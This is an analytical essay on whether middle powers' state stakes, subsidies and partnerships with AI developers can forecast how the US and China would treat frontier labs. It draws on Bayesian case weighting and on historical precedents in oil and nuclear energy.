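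One worry is that a government will regulate a company less strictly once it owns part of it. Strict enforcement lowers the company's value, the state loses money as a shareholder, and ministers who notice the loss have influence over the regulator. That last step is the easiest to prevent, which is the purpose of Kalash's separate fund. HUMAIN has no such separation at the top, because its chairman is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister. So if someone showed that Saudi regulators were lenient with HUMAIN, it would be a warning about an American stake run from the White House, but much weaker evidence about a stake held by an independent fund.

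The size of the stake also matters. Slough and Tyson distinguish a mechanism's influence from the effect researchers measure, and note that different doses of a treatment can produce different measured effects. A 2% stake in India's Sarvam, at its $1.5 billion valuation, would be worth $30 million, which a finance ministry could ignore. The proposed stake in OpenAI would be worth more than a thousand times as much, and a ministry probably could not ignore it.

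A little evidence suggests that state shareholders behave alike in middle and leading powers. According to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, the French government used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures, and the Trump administration used its veto over U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open. But this is an opinion piece against public stakes, and two selected examples don't show how often governments leave such companies alone. SAN also notes that the U.S. Steel arrangement gave the government a veto without equity, so it could interfere without owning shares. And both examples show a government interfering more, while Kalash is worried about one that regulates less. A government could do both, but a forecaster has to say which behavior the middle powers' arrangements are supposed to predict.

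The evidence is even weaker for AI developers. India's IT ministry, part of a government that may become a shareholder in Sarvam, defended the company over its Chinese models, but a ministry that had only funded the company might have said the same. Still, the middle-power cases are probably most useful for studying mechanisms. The United States and India need to be similar only in the steps of a mechanism, and researchers can check those one by one.

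### Which cases bear on what is likely

To say that an arrangement is likely, a forecaster needs to know how often governments chose it when they could have. A government that chose it was clearly able to, so the forecaster mainly needs to check whether the others were. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) advises researchers to study "negative" cases, where an event did not happen, only if it could have happened. For example, a country where revolution was never possible doesn't help test a theory of revolutions.

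Under this principle, whether a country counts as a negative case depends on the event being forecast. If the event is a government taking command of a frontier lab, France does not count, because it has no frontier lab. Its restraint is not evidence of any government's preferences, and the same is true of every other country in the table. France does count if the event is a government owning a majority of a domestic AI developer, since it could have tried to buy far more of Mistral than it did. So does Britain, which considered building a national model and decided not to. The cases can therefore inform a forecast about ordinary AI developers, but to apply them to frontier labs, the forecaster has to argue that the two are alike in the relevant ways.

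Being at the frontier is also a matter of degree, and Mahoney and Goertz leave the researcher to choose and justify a cutoff. *Appendix F*, from a book on state intervention in mergers, objects that such choices are subjective and always open to counterargument. It tries two cutoffs, the median and the average of each variable, and can dismiss only a negligible number of cases with either. The cutoff could matter more in AI. A lower threshold for training computation could reclassify France or Canada, two of the most informative middle-power cases, as a leading power, which would make that case direct evidence about states with a frontier lab.

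Political scientists call the larger step, from ordinary developers in some countries to frontier labs in others, transportability. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) defines this as applying a result to a different population, and distinguishes it from generalizability, which is reasoning from a sample back to the population it was drawn from. Reasoning from middle powers to the United States is transportability by definition, because a middle power that acquired a frontier developer would no longer be a middle power. Transportability is usually harder. A sample gives no selection bias if it includes the whole population, or if the average effect is the same inside and outside the sample. The sample can't include a different target population, so avoiding selection bias depends on the average effect being the same in both.

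Findley and colleagues list six things that can differ between the original study and the target: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. At least three of them differ between the middle-power cases and an American lab near AGI. The units are different states, the outcome is control of a frontier lab instead of a champion, and the time is a future year when officials believe AGI is close. In one of their examples, a hypothetical survey experiment on aid and social trust in Liberia, the results might carry over to another year or to another measure of trust, but not when both change at once. Their warning applies here because nobody can change one thing and hold the others fixed.

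### A worked example

How far these cases should move a forecast depends partly on how firmly the forecaster holds it, because new evidence should move a firm opinion less than a loose one. The following figures are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the American government will own a majority of a frontier lab by the time one reaches AGI. She expresses both this estimate and how firmly she holds it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its two numbers work like a tally of earlier cases. Beta(1,9) amounts to having seen one case with majority ownership and nine without, and its average is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

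She then looks at ten middle-power cases and finds majority state ownership in two. If she counts them in full, she adds two to the first number and eight to the second. Her distribution becomes Beta(3,17), and her forecast rises to 3/20, or 15%. Counting them in full assumes that a Saudi or Korean case is as strong evidence about the United States as an American case.

If she thinks that is too generous, she can discount the cases with a power prior, a method for combining data from different populations that is covered in the review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026). It raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0 and 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) explains that a power of 1 means trusting the outside data completely and a power of 0 means ignoring them. For an underlying rate *p*, the likelihood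 of two cases in ten is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)⁸. Raised to the power of 0.1, it becomes *p*^0.2 (1 − *p*)^0.8, so the ten cases add only 0.2 and 0.8 to the tally instead of 2 and 8. The result is Beta(1.2, 9.8), with an average of 1.2/11, or 10.9%.

She might also doubt that her ten cases are independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies, and Francis Galton objected that some of them might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. Counting each society separately would then exaggerate the evidence. Governments also copy one another, and if that leaves only four independent cases with the same proportion of majority ownership, they add 0.8 and 3.2 to the tally. That gives Beta(1.8, 12.2) and a forecast of 1.8/14, or 12.9%.

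| How she counts the ten cases | Added for majority ownership | Added against | New distribution | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 9) | 10% |
| A tenth of full weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | Beta(1.2, 9.8) | 10.9% |
| As four independent cases | 0.8 | 3.2 | Beta(1.8, 12.2) | 12.9% |
| In full | 2 | 8 | Beta(3, 17) | 15% |

Even a little imitation among the ten cases could reduce them to the equivalent of four independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated cases gives an effective number of 10/(1 + 9*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two of them, and this falls to four when *r* is only about 0.17. The real cases have obvious links. For example, France and Germany have separate rows in the table, but the same European law determines their entries on access and decision rights, so in those two columns they are closer to one case than two.

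Some of the copying may also run from the United States to middle powers, which would weaken the argument. The American government acquired its stake in Intel in 2025 by converting subsidies into shares (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). India's plans for Sarvam and Soket, which also turn public support into shares, became public later. There is no evidence that India took the idea from the United States, but if it did, its choice would hardly help predict American policy.

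Imitation can also change the proportion. If one of the two majority owners copied the other and the remaining eight cases are independent, the forecaster has one case in nine, and her forecast falls to 2/19, or 10.5%. Applying the possibility principle can raise the forecast. If five of the eight governments without majority ownership never had a developer they could have bought, she should drop them, which leaves two cases in five and a forecast of 3/15, or 20%. So excluding irrelevant cases doesn't necessarily support the sceptics' argument.

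Apart from these adjustments to the count, the forecast is (1 + 2*w*)/(10 + 10*w*), where *w* is the weight of a middle-power case compared with an American one. The four-case version sets *w* to 0.4. Someone who thinks the middle-power cases are a preview and someone who thinks they are nearly worthless can agree on the starting forecast, the two cases in ten and the arithmetic, and disagree only about *w*.

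Forecasters cannot calculate how much weight to give these cases. In the basic version of the method, the analyst fixes the weight in advance, and a wrong choice can bias the result, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026). Newer versions estimate the weight from how well the outside data agree with data from the target population. This works in medicine because a new trial has at least some patients of its own. But no American or Chinese lab has reached AGI, so forecasters have no target cases for comparison and must justify the weight by arguing about motives and circumstances.

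The effect of a given weight also depends on how firm the starting view is. If the forecaster had begun with Beta(10,90), which also averages 10% but stands for a hundred imaginary cases, counting the ten real ones in full would give 12/110, or 10.9%. The looser starting view gives the same forecast with the real cases at a tenth of their weight. People can therefore report the same forecast while disagreeing about how much middle powers matter, or agree about that and still report different forecasts.

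### Arrangements missing from the cases

A leading power may choose an arrangement that no middle power has tried. Even if the ten invented cases were a random sample from the right population, an arrangement absent from all ten could still occur in as much as 26% of that population, at the 95% confidence level.

Writers on AGI have described end states that don't appear in the table. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single American government project, much like the one Aschenbrenner predicted. If the project monopolized computing resources, nobody else could train a frontier model, so the government would have something close to a ban without literally nationalizing any company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. The partnership would concentrate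 frontier training in one computing cluster with several decision-makers, partly because a purely national project might frighten other states into racing. American officials have also improvised measures, such as the temporary restriction on Fable 5.

How much weight an arrangement's absence deserves depends on why it is absent. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10% probability, again as Beta(1,9), of a single government project that shuts out all other frontier developers, and finds no example in ten middle-power cases. If she counted all ten cases in full, her forecast would fall to 5%. But no middle power could have created such a project, because none had frontier developers to shut out and none controlled the chips those developers need. By Mahoney and Goertz's principle, these cases are irrelevant, and she should stay at 10%.

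The absence of takeovers is more informative. France and India could have nationalized a private AI developer but didn't, and Moscow let private investors buy Yandex's Russian business instead of taking it over. If the forecaster is asking whether Washington will take over an existing private lab, state developers like HUMAIN and TII no longer count as examples, so she has none in ten cases instead of two. Giving these cases full weight would then lower her forecast from 10% to 5%, whereas it raised her forecast to 15% on the broader question of majority ownership.

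## The objection that states without the frontier must buy, subsidize or partner

No middle power has taken command of a frontier lab, and sceptics have a simple explanation: no middle power has had one to command, let alone one close to AGI. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A state without the frontier can get advanced AI only by buying it, subsidizing a domestic developer or partnering with a foreign one.
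2. Lacking the frontier is what explains the arrangements that middle powers have made.
3. The United States and China have the frontier, so they are free of this constraint.
4. Arrangements with different causes are uninformative about one another.

These need separate answers, because a sceptic can be right about the cost of the frontier and still wrong about what follows from it.

### What it costs to reach the frontier

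The United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Catching up gets more expensive every year. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a preprint by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), cites estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, and a 1-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion.

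Britain has committed £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That averages more than $140 billion per firm, or roughly Britain's entire commitment every week.

The comparison slightly overstates the sceptics' case, since those firms also serve customers worldwide and a national lab would not have to. A fairer comparison may be with what one lab pays for computing. The policy researcher Leicht (2026) reports in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI. At that price, Britain's £2 billion would cover about two months of rent.

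Matching an old model is much easier than matching the frontier. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a fixed budget goes roughly 2.8 times further each year. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

But a state with a fixed budget falls further behind each year. Suppose it matches the frontier today and never raises its spending. Better algorithms improve its models by a factor of 2.8 a year. The leaders get the same algorithms and also increase their spending 3.5-fold each year, so their models improve by a factor of about 9.9. After *t* years the state reaches the level the leaders reached after *s* years, where 9.9^*s* = 2.8^*t*, so *s* is about 0.45*t*. The state is therefore six or seven months behind after one year and about thirteen after two. The calculation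 leaves out cheaper chips, which would shorten the lag somewhat, and the leaders' accumulated know-how, which would lengthen it.

### Import or compete

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht makes the most detailed case that middle powers should import frontier models instead of trying to build them. He gives three reasons why they need the best systems, not just good ones. Their firms will compete with foreign firms that have better AI, their officials will face a flood of AI-generated filings and legal challenges, and their enemies will attack them with stolen or near-frontier models. He also thinks middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build such systems. He says even their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

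Leicht's sharpest criticism is of national champions. A government that has put a few hundred million into a domestic developer finds it embarrassing to admit failure, so it waits year after year. It may also push agencies and companies to use the champion's weaker product. His example is French civil servants, who he says struggle with a home-grown video-call tool before giving up and using the phone.

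Importing has its own risks, and Leicht separates them by severity:

- A supplier might raise prices or withhold its best version, and the remedy is being able to switch to another.
- It might ration access because it wants the computing power for something else. No country can stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so Leicht recommends using many providers and building some data centres at home.
- A foreign government might cut off supply altogether. Against that he suggests secure domestic facilities for national-security work and a "fast follower", a developer that stays a little behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies.

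Ordinary commercial subscriptions offer almost none of this protection. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the labs and let domestic companies buy under those terms.

The American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made Leicht take the alternative more seriously. He argued that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is too volatile to rely on, a middle power needs its own frontier lab, whatever the price, which he put at roughly $500 billion over four years.

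| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres (5–6 gigawatts) | $275–300bn |
| Keeping voters and host regions on side | $80bn |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65bn |
| Computing power to use before the new data centres open | $25bn |
| Buying teams and technology from existing developers | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
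| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht calls them guesses and is confident only of the order of magnitude. No single middle power could pay, so he proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join. Its governments would own the resulting lab and might later sell part of it. They would also have to stop Washington from blocking the chips by threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need.

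Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and he also rejects a partial effort. If the United States withholds its frontier models, he argues, a fast follower can't see them well enough to copy them, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This overlooks the cases in between, such as short restrictions. Foreign customers regained access to Anthropic's more widely used model on 1 July, less than three weeks after the restriction, and a fallback that is a year behind could be very useful for three weeks. Leicht's earlier essay gave Mistral that role.

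The sceptics' claim that states without the frontier must buy, subsidize or partner is close to literally true for a single country, because of the cost of reaching the frontier. A large enough coalition could apparently pay that cost, but its members lack the political will to do so.

### Options the objection leaves out

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi own their AI developers, which isn't buying, subsidizing or partnering in the ordinary sense. Whether ownership counts as a fourth option depends on what the state is trying to get.

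If the aim is frontier AI, owning a developer that trails the frontier is a form of subsidy. Aramco's $2.6 billion works roughly like a grant to HUMAIN, which still depends on foreign partners for the most advanced technology. But subsidies don't produce frontier AI either. India's support for Sarvam pays for a domestic alternative, and a ministry that wants the most capable model still has to buy it from abroad. Ownership is clearly a separate option, though, when the question is who controls a developer. A ministry that gives a grant can stop paying, but an owner can also replace the management. Washington could choose to own a developer too, so sceptics can't dismiss ownership as something governments do only because they lack frontier AI.

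A state can also download a model, and nobody can switch off its copy. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, looks at 40 government-backed language-model projects that disclose how they build their models. Seventeen start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and four do both.

Such models are better than sceptics might expect, but a wide gap remains on some tasks. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first break-in to full control. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or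 seven out of ten for the strongest American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

Downloading is an uncertain long-term plan, because a developer can keep its next model private. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that middle powers can least safely rely on Chinese models in national security, one of the fields where they most need the frontier. Hardware is also an obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

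Partnerships also vary widely. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the partner country in an American "sovereign AI" deal decides how to configure the systems and sets the rules for their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control. The partner therefore has no say over whether the supply continues.

A government can also regulate how companies deploy foreign models, which is the option Schwab and colleagues study. They report Leicht's view that middle powers could never do much to restrain frontier development through domestic rules, and that trying has become counterproductive.

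The sceptics' list is therefore too short, but they need only the narrower premise that a state without a frontier developer can't give orders to one. That premise is true almost by definition, and every option above is consistent with it.

### Gerschenkron and the Korean steel mill

The idea that latecomers deal with industry differently from leaders is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote that an advanced industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron called this a half-truth. He agreed that Germany had broadly followed England's path, but argued that a backward country may develop in a fundamentally different way because it is backward. People who treat middle powers as a preview reverse Marx's claim by expecting the followers to show the leaders their future. Gerschenkron's objection applies to both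 claims because it rests on the difference in starting conditions.

Gerschenkron's explanation was that latecomers find substitutes for what they lack. England industrialized first and could rely largely on markets. Germany was short of capital, and large banks supplied it. Russia was further behind still, so the state took a more direct role. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, summarizes the theory as saying that the gap between other countries' achievements and stagnation at home creates political pressure for new institutions. The further behind a country is, the more its government intervenes to direct capital, and the more its industry relies on large plants and borrowed technology.

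Much of this fits AI. American companies attracted about $286 billion of private AI investment in 2025, and no middle power has a venture market that could fund a frontier lab. Wealth funds and treasuries supply part of the missing money. HUMAIN, for example, borrowed technology by building its Arabic models on an American one.

Gerschenkron's theory does less well at ranking the cases. Kenya is further from the frontier than Saudi Arabia, yet its main AI project, a data-centre campus running on geothermal power, depends on foreign partners rather than a state champion. A government can substitute for private capital only if it has capital of its own. In a related criticism, Fishlow argues that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the domestic groups competing to control the state, and that failed attempts at development played little part in his theory.

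Gerschenkron's theory also explains only why a government would supply money. American labs have plenty of private money, so by his reasoning Washington should have less need to fund or own them, which supports the sceptics. But Washington's main reason for intervening is security, and a theory about missing capital can't be used to predict when a government with rich private labs will block a release.

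South Korean steel is the standard counterexample to the advice that latecomers should give up. *Against Comparative Advantage* recounts that in 1969 the World Bank concluded South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that its resources would produce more value in other industries. The country had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer was next door in Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to POSCO, the planned steelmaker. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 POSCO's costs were lower than those of its Japanese rival. The World Bank later admitted that it hadn't expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage.

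This is a good argument against treating the lack of a frontier lab as permanent, but a weaker one for thinking that a middle power could copy POSCO in AI. POSCO is a single success chosen in hindsight, which leaves out the state steel mills that failed. A new mill also stays competitive for years, whereas the state with a fixed training budget was half a year behind after twelve months. *Against Comparative Advantage* itself recommends only that state-backed labs improve on the best public models, as a fallback and a bargaining chip, while access to American frontier models remains the priority.

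South Korea is still the middle power most worth watching. Its science ministry, citing a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. If a South Korean developer reached the frontier, forecasters could compare how the same government treated its labs before and after, which nobody can do today.

### The same lack, different arrangements

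Every middle power lacks a frontier developer, so that lack can't explain why their arrangements differ. Saudi Arabia owns its champion, South Korea makes private teams compete for support, and Britain signs memoranda with foreign labs. Japan has Noetra, a venture that develops models for robots and industry and has 44 investors, including banks and manufacturers.

Wealth is an obvious possible explanation for the differences between these states. By mid-2026, CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing sovereign AI projects, up from 16 governments in 2023, and 40% of the countries in its index were backing just one project. In an earlier version of the index, the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

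The form of government and the ownership of local industry probably matter too. A crown prince can make himself chairman of the national AI company, while an Indian ministry has to defend its support for Sarvam in public. France had an independent developer to support in Mistral, but Britain's strongest lab already belonged to Alphabet.

It is hard to tell these causes apart with so few cases. The two governments that own their developers, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, are both rich monarchies with large state investors. Any one of those features, or all of them together, could explain the ownership.

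The same features also separate the United States from China. China is a one-party state, and its reported private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion, less than a twentieth of America's, although Brookings notes that the figure excludes much state-directed funding. If political system and source of capital shape what middle powers do, they should also shape what leading powers do, and a forecaster shouldn't expect Washington and Beijing to make the same choices just because both have frontier labs. State ownership in the Gulf might be more relevant to Beijing, and India's or France's dealings with private companies more relevant to Washington. This is a conjecture, but the sceptics' explanation excludes it because they sort states only by whether they have frontier labs.

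We can't tell from the available data how much lacking the frontier causes governments to buy, subsidize or partner. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes American and Chinese projects, so every country in it lacks the frontier. A researcher would need to compare these countries with ones that have it, and there are only two, the United States and China.

### A country with the frontier and a government without it

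The United States has frontier models, but its government buys them from private companies rather than training its own. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems they use for missions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they give the same advice to states that depend on American AI. As a buyer, the Pentagon is in a fairly similar position to the French armed forces, which use Mistral's models under a framework agreement.

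Sceptics can reply that the Pentagon's suppliers are subject to American law. When an American lab withdraws a model, France can complain but can't order the lab to restore it. Washington can make a lab withdraw a model, as it showed in June 2026. This reply is good, and it means the objection should be about jurisdiction. Neither the American government nor the middle powers have a frontier model of their own, but only the American government has legal power over the people who make frontier models.

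It is less clear how far that power goes. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon proposed a theory of how leverage shifts between a government and a company, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) lays out its steps. A foreign mining company can choose among several countries and has skills the host government lacks, so it gets good terms. Then it invests in a mine it can't move. The government sees large profits leaving the country, local firms learn the business, and the company becomes easier to replace. The government can then raise taxes, demand new conditions or take the mine.

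Chile nationalized two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had built no domestic alliances, got nothing. So even in mining, where the theory fits best, a company's earlier alliances affected how much the government paid to take it over.

Outside natural resources the theory works much less well. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It found that where technology keeps changing, the company loses bargaining power very slowly and may even gain it over time. A government that seizes a factory gets the current product but loses access to the next one. The study measured success by how much of each subsidiary the American parent still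 owned. That is a serious limitation for AI, because a government can control a lab's releases without changing who owns it.

AI looks more like Kobrin's changing industries than like copper. If the Emirates seized the chips in an American-run data centre, they might also get a copy of some model, but it would soon be out of date, and they would probably get no newer ones. A middle power therefore shouldn't gain much leverage over a foreign lab just because the lab has built something on its territory.

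Washington starts in a stronger position with an American lab because the lab's headquarters, most of its leaders and much of its computing power are already in the country. The lab can't easily threaten to leave. Vernon was writing about foreign companies, so applying his theory to domestic ones is only an analogy. Eden and colleagues also warn that the United States as a host won't have the same goals as an emerging economy. They would replace the single bargain with repeated bargaining over many policies, which suits a lab negotiating with Washington over contracts, export licences and testing at once.

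But Washington also depends on the labs' researchers for the next model. It can forbid a release with a letter, but a lab it had seized would produce a better model only if the researchers kept working there, and some of them could leave for a rival or another country. Jurisdiction gives a government much more power to stop a lab than to make it succeed, so a forecast that Washington will take over a lab and run it well needs an argument about the staff that a forecast of restricted releases does not.

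The leading powers also rely on foreign suppliers. American chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and Leicht bases his coalition's defence on that dependence.

### Different causes, shared mechanisms

Even if middle powers made all their arrangements because they lack frontier AI, we could still learn from these cases about any mechanism that can also work in states that have it.

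The fear of losing access to a foreign model depends on lacking frontier models at home. It helps explain why Japan and several European governments pay for domestic alternatives. Washington has little reason to share that fear, so those decisions deserve almost no weight in a forecast about the United States.

The reluctance to admit that a champion has failed, by contrast, requires only a minister who has publicly backed a developer and would be embarrassed by its collapse. An American president who had bought shares in a lab could be in that position, and might steer contracts towards the lab or ignore bad test results. The effect would be harder to see than in France, because an American lab's model might be the best available anyway. Leicht's evidence for this reluctance is mostly anecdotal.

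The need for a steady supply of new models restrains governments with and without frontier labs, but it restrains Washington less than India. India would set back its own plans if it drove Sarvam's engineers away. Washington can choose among several frontier labs, so it could punish one and buy from another, and the order to use diverse suppliers makes that easier. A forecast of American restraint based on India's would have to allow for this difference.

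Under the strict version of the objection, *w*, the weight of the middle-power cases in the earlier worked example, is zero for every question. It should be close to zero for whether Washington will take command of a frontier lab, and higher for how Washington would treat a lab in which it owned shares. Researchers could begin to check the claim about shares in India. If the government's support for Sarvam converts into shares, they could compare how often ministries choose Sarvam over better models before and after the conversion.

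## Whether leaders and followers made the same arrangements in earlier strategic technologies

AI has only two leading powers, so forecasters need to look at other technologies to learn how being ahead changes a government's behaviour. Oil, nuclear energy, computers and radio each had a leading country and several followers, and in each case governments worried about depending on other countries. If followers' arrangements with their companies predict the leader's, the leader should have made similar ones. Sceptics of that idea would expect the leader to have left its companies in private hands, because it could already get what it wanted from them.

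The technology's military character could instead explain why the leader and the followers made the same arrangements, if some technologies matter so much in war that every government takes them over. It can't by itself explain why their arrangements differed, because the leader and the followers share it.

### Oil

The United States led in oil, producing more than 63% of the world's petroleum between 1859 and 1941, according to *Investigation of Petroleum Resources in Relation to the National Welfare* (Senate Special Committee Investigating Petroleum Resources, 1947). Britain and France had almost no oil at home.

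Britain dealt with this by buying control of an oil company. On 17 June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked the House of Commons for money to take control of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. According to the Press Association's *Persian Oilfields*, he said the purchase would stop Shell from taking over the company and let the government control the price it paid for fuel. That report gives the sum as £2 million, while Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company* (1914) gives £2.2 million. The larger figure is the total, of which the government spent £2 million on ordinary shares and lent the company nearly all the rest.

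The British government bought 51% of the company that became British Petroleum and gained a controlling voice in its affairs, according to *The Purchase of the British Government's Shares in the British Petroleum Company*. It could appoint two directors with veto power, but the Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters such as foreign policy and naval supply. Managers made the other decisions. Britain still owned 51% in 1951, when Iran nationalized the company's operations there, according to History Today's *The Iranian Oil Fields are Nationalised*.

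France was slower to buy shares. In 1924 its government had the industrialist Ernest Mercier form the Compagnie française des pétroles (CFP) with money from banks and oil firms. CFP managed France's share in Iraqi oil alongside British, Dutch and American partners, under the 1928 agreement described in *From the Jaws of Defeat*. The state took 25% of CFP in 1929 and raised its holding to 35% in 1931.

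The American government tried to follow in 1943 with the California-Arabian Standard Oil Company (Casoc), which held the main Saudi oil concession. Standard Oil of California and the Texas Company each owned half of Casoc. *U.S. Middle East Oil* (Ralph, 1972) traces the attempt to the owners' own appeal to the government. Early that year they went to Washington to ask for American aid for the Saudi king, because they feared that Britain, which was lending him money, would take over their concession. In February President Roosevelt made Saudi Arabia eligible for aid.

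Harold Ickes, the interior secretary and wartime petroleum administrator, wanted the government to own the oil. Military planners were predicting a shortage, and on 30 June the government created the Petroleum Reserves Corporation to acquire reserves abroad, with Ickes as its president. Secretary of State Cordell Hull preferred a contract under which Casoc would keep an agreed amount of oil in the ground for the armed forces. Roosevelt chose to buy shares, although his advisers warned him that this could provoke a bitter political attack at home and encourage Latin American governments to nationalize their own oil.

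Ickes first asked for all of Casoc, then 70%, then 51%, and finally a third. The last proposal would have given the government and the two parent companies equal shares, according to *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Murray)*. The talks collapsed that autumn.

The participants disagreed about why the talks failed. Ickes said the companies lost interest once the German general Rommel no longer threatened the Middle East, but Axis forces in North Africa had surrendered in May 1943, about three months before the talks began. Ickes also accused the companies of lobbying Congress against any deal while pretending to negotiate with him. W. S. S. Rogers, the Texas Company's chairman, said the two sides had nearly agreed one morning and that Ickes called off the talks the same afternoon.

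Herbert Feis, a State Department economist who took part, gave the more convincing explanation that the two sides couldn't agree on a price, which Ralph also prefers. The oil companies feared that the government would enter their business worldwide, and that foreign rulers would hesitate to grant concessions to a company backed by the American government. The evidence about the Saudi king's view is contradictory and comes from people with an interest in the answer. Ickes wrote in January 1944 that the king would reportedly welcome the American government as a part-owner. The Senate Special Committee Investigating Petroleum Resources cites an oil executive's recollection that the king was glad to deal with a company that stayed out of politics.

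The State Department then made it difficult to try again. In a November 1943 letter, *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of the Interior (Ickes)*, Hull complained that announcing plans and then dropping them would make the Saudis doubt American commitment. Murray recommended ending the share negotiations because they might interfere with planned talks with Britain. In a January 1944 memo, *Memorandum by the Executive Officer of the Army-Navy Petroleum Board (Carter)*, the naval officer proposed a government-owned pipeline instead, with an option on at least a billion barrels of oil. Senators objected to that too, and the government abandoned it.

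Both governments wanted shares because of military need, but only Britain got them, probably mainly because the companies' finances differed. Anglo-Persian was short of capital in 1914 and welcomed the state's money. Casoc's parent companies were rich and wanted diplomatic protection, so they could refuse the government's offer. The leading American AI labs are more like Casoc in this respect because they have ample private funding.

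The attempt is still the best historical evidence that followers' arrangements can preview what a leader will want. The United States was producing more oil than anyone else, but its officials had begun to fear dependence. Carter thought known American reserves were inadequate for both the war and the peace. Ickes, who was worried about Britain, argued that American participation had to be "of a sovereign character" to match its competitors. The country's position as leader therefore helps explain both the attempt and its failure, since a leader that expects to lose its lead may start to think like a follower.

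### Nuclear energy

The United States also led in nuclear energy, but its arrangement was much closer to the followers'. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it a near-monopoly. The commission owned the country's fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Private companies couldn't own a reactor capable of producing significant amounts of that material, and the law restricted sharing nuclear information even with wartime allies.

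France had created its own state body, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, in October 1945. In Britain the Ministry of Supply ran the nuclear programme until 1954, when a new public body, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, took over. All three governments put weapons research and fissile material production under state control.

The military character of nuclear technology explains government control of it better than a country's position at the frontier does. The United States had just used the bomb and wanted to keep it from others. The followers wanted a bomb of their own, or at least the ability to build one, and American restrictions gave Britain a further reason to work alone. Despite their different positions and partly different motives, none of these governments would leave the technology to private owners.

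However, the government had paid for the wartime Manhattan Project and owned its main plants, so the 1946 act mostly moved them from the army to a civilian agency and didn't nationalize a private industry. Companies and universities continued to run many of the plants under contract. For example, General Electric operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The act is therefore better evidence about what a government does with a technology it developed than about how it would treat a lab like OpenAI.

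The Canadian case is closer to a real takeover. Canada's government secretly bought shares in Eldorado, a private company that mined and refined uranium, and expropriated the rest in 1944. Canada was a close partner in the Allied bomb project but had no bomb programme of its own. The case shows that a government can take over a supplier for military reasons without leading in the technology.

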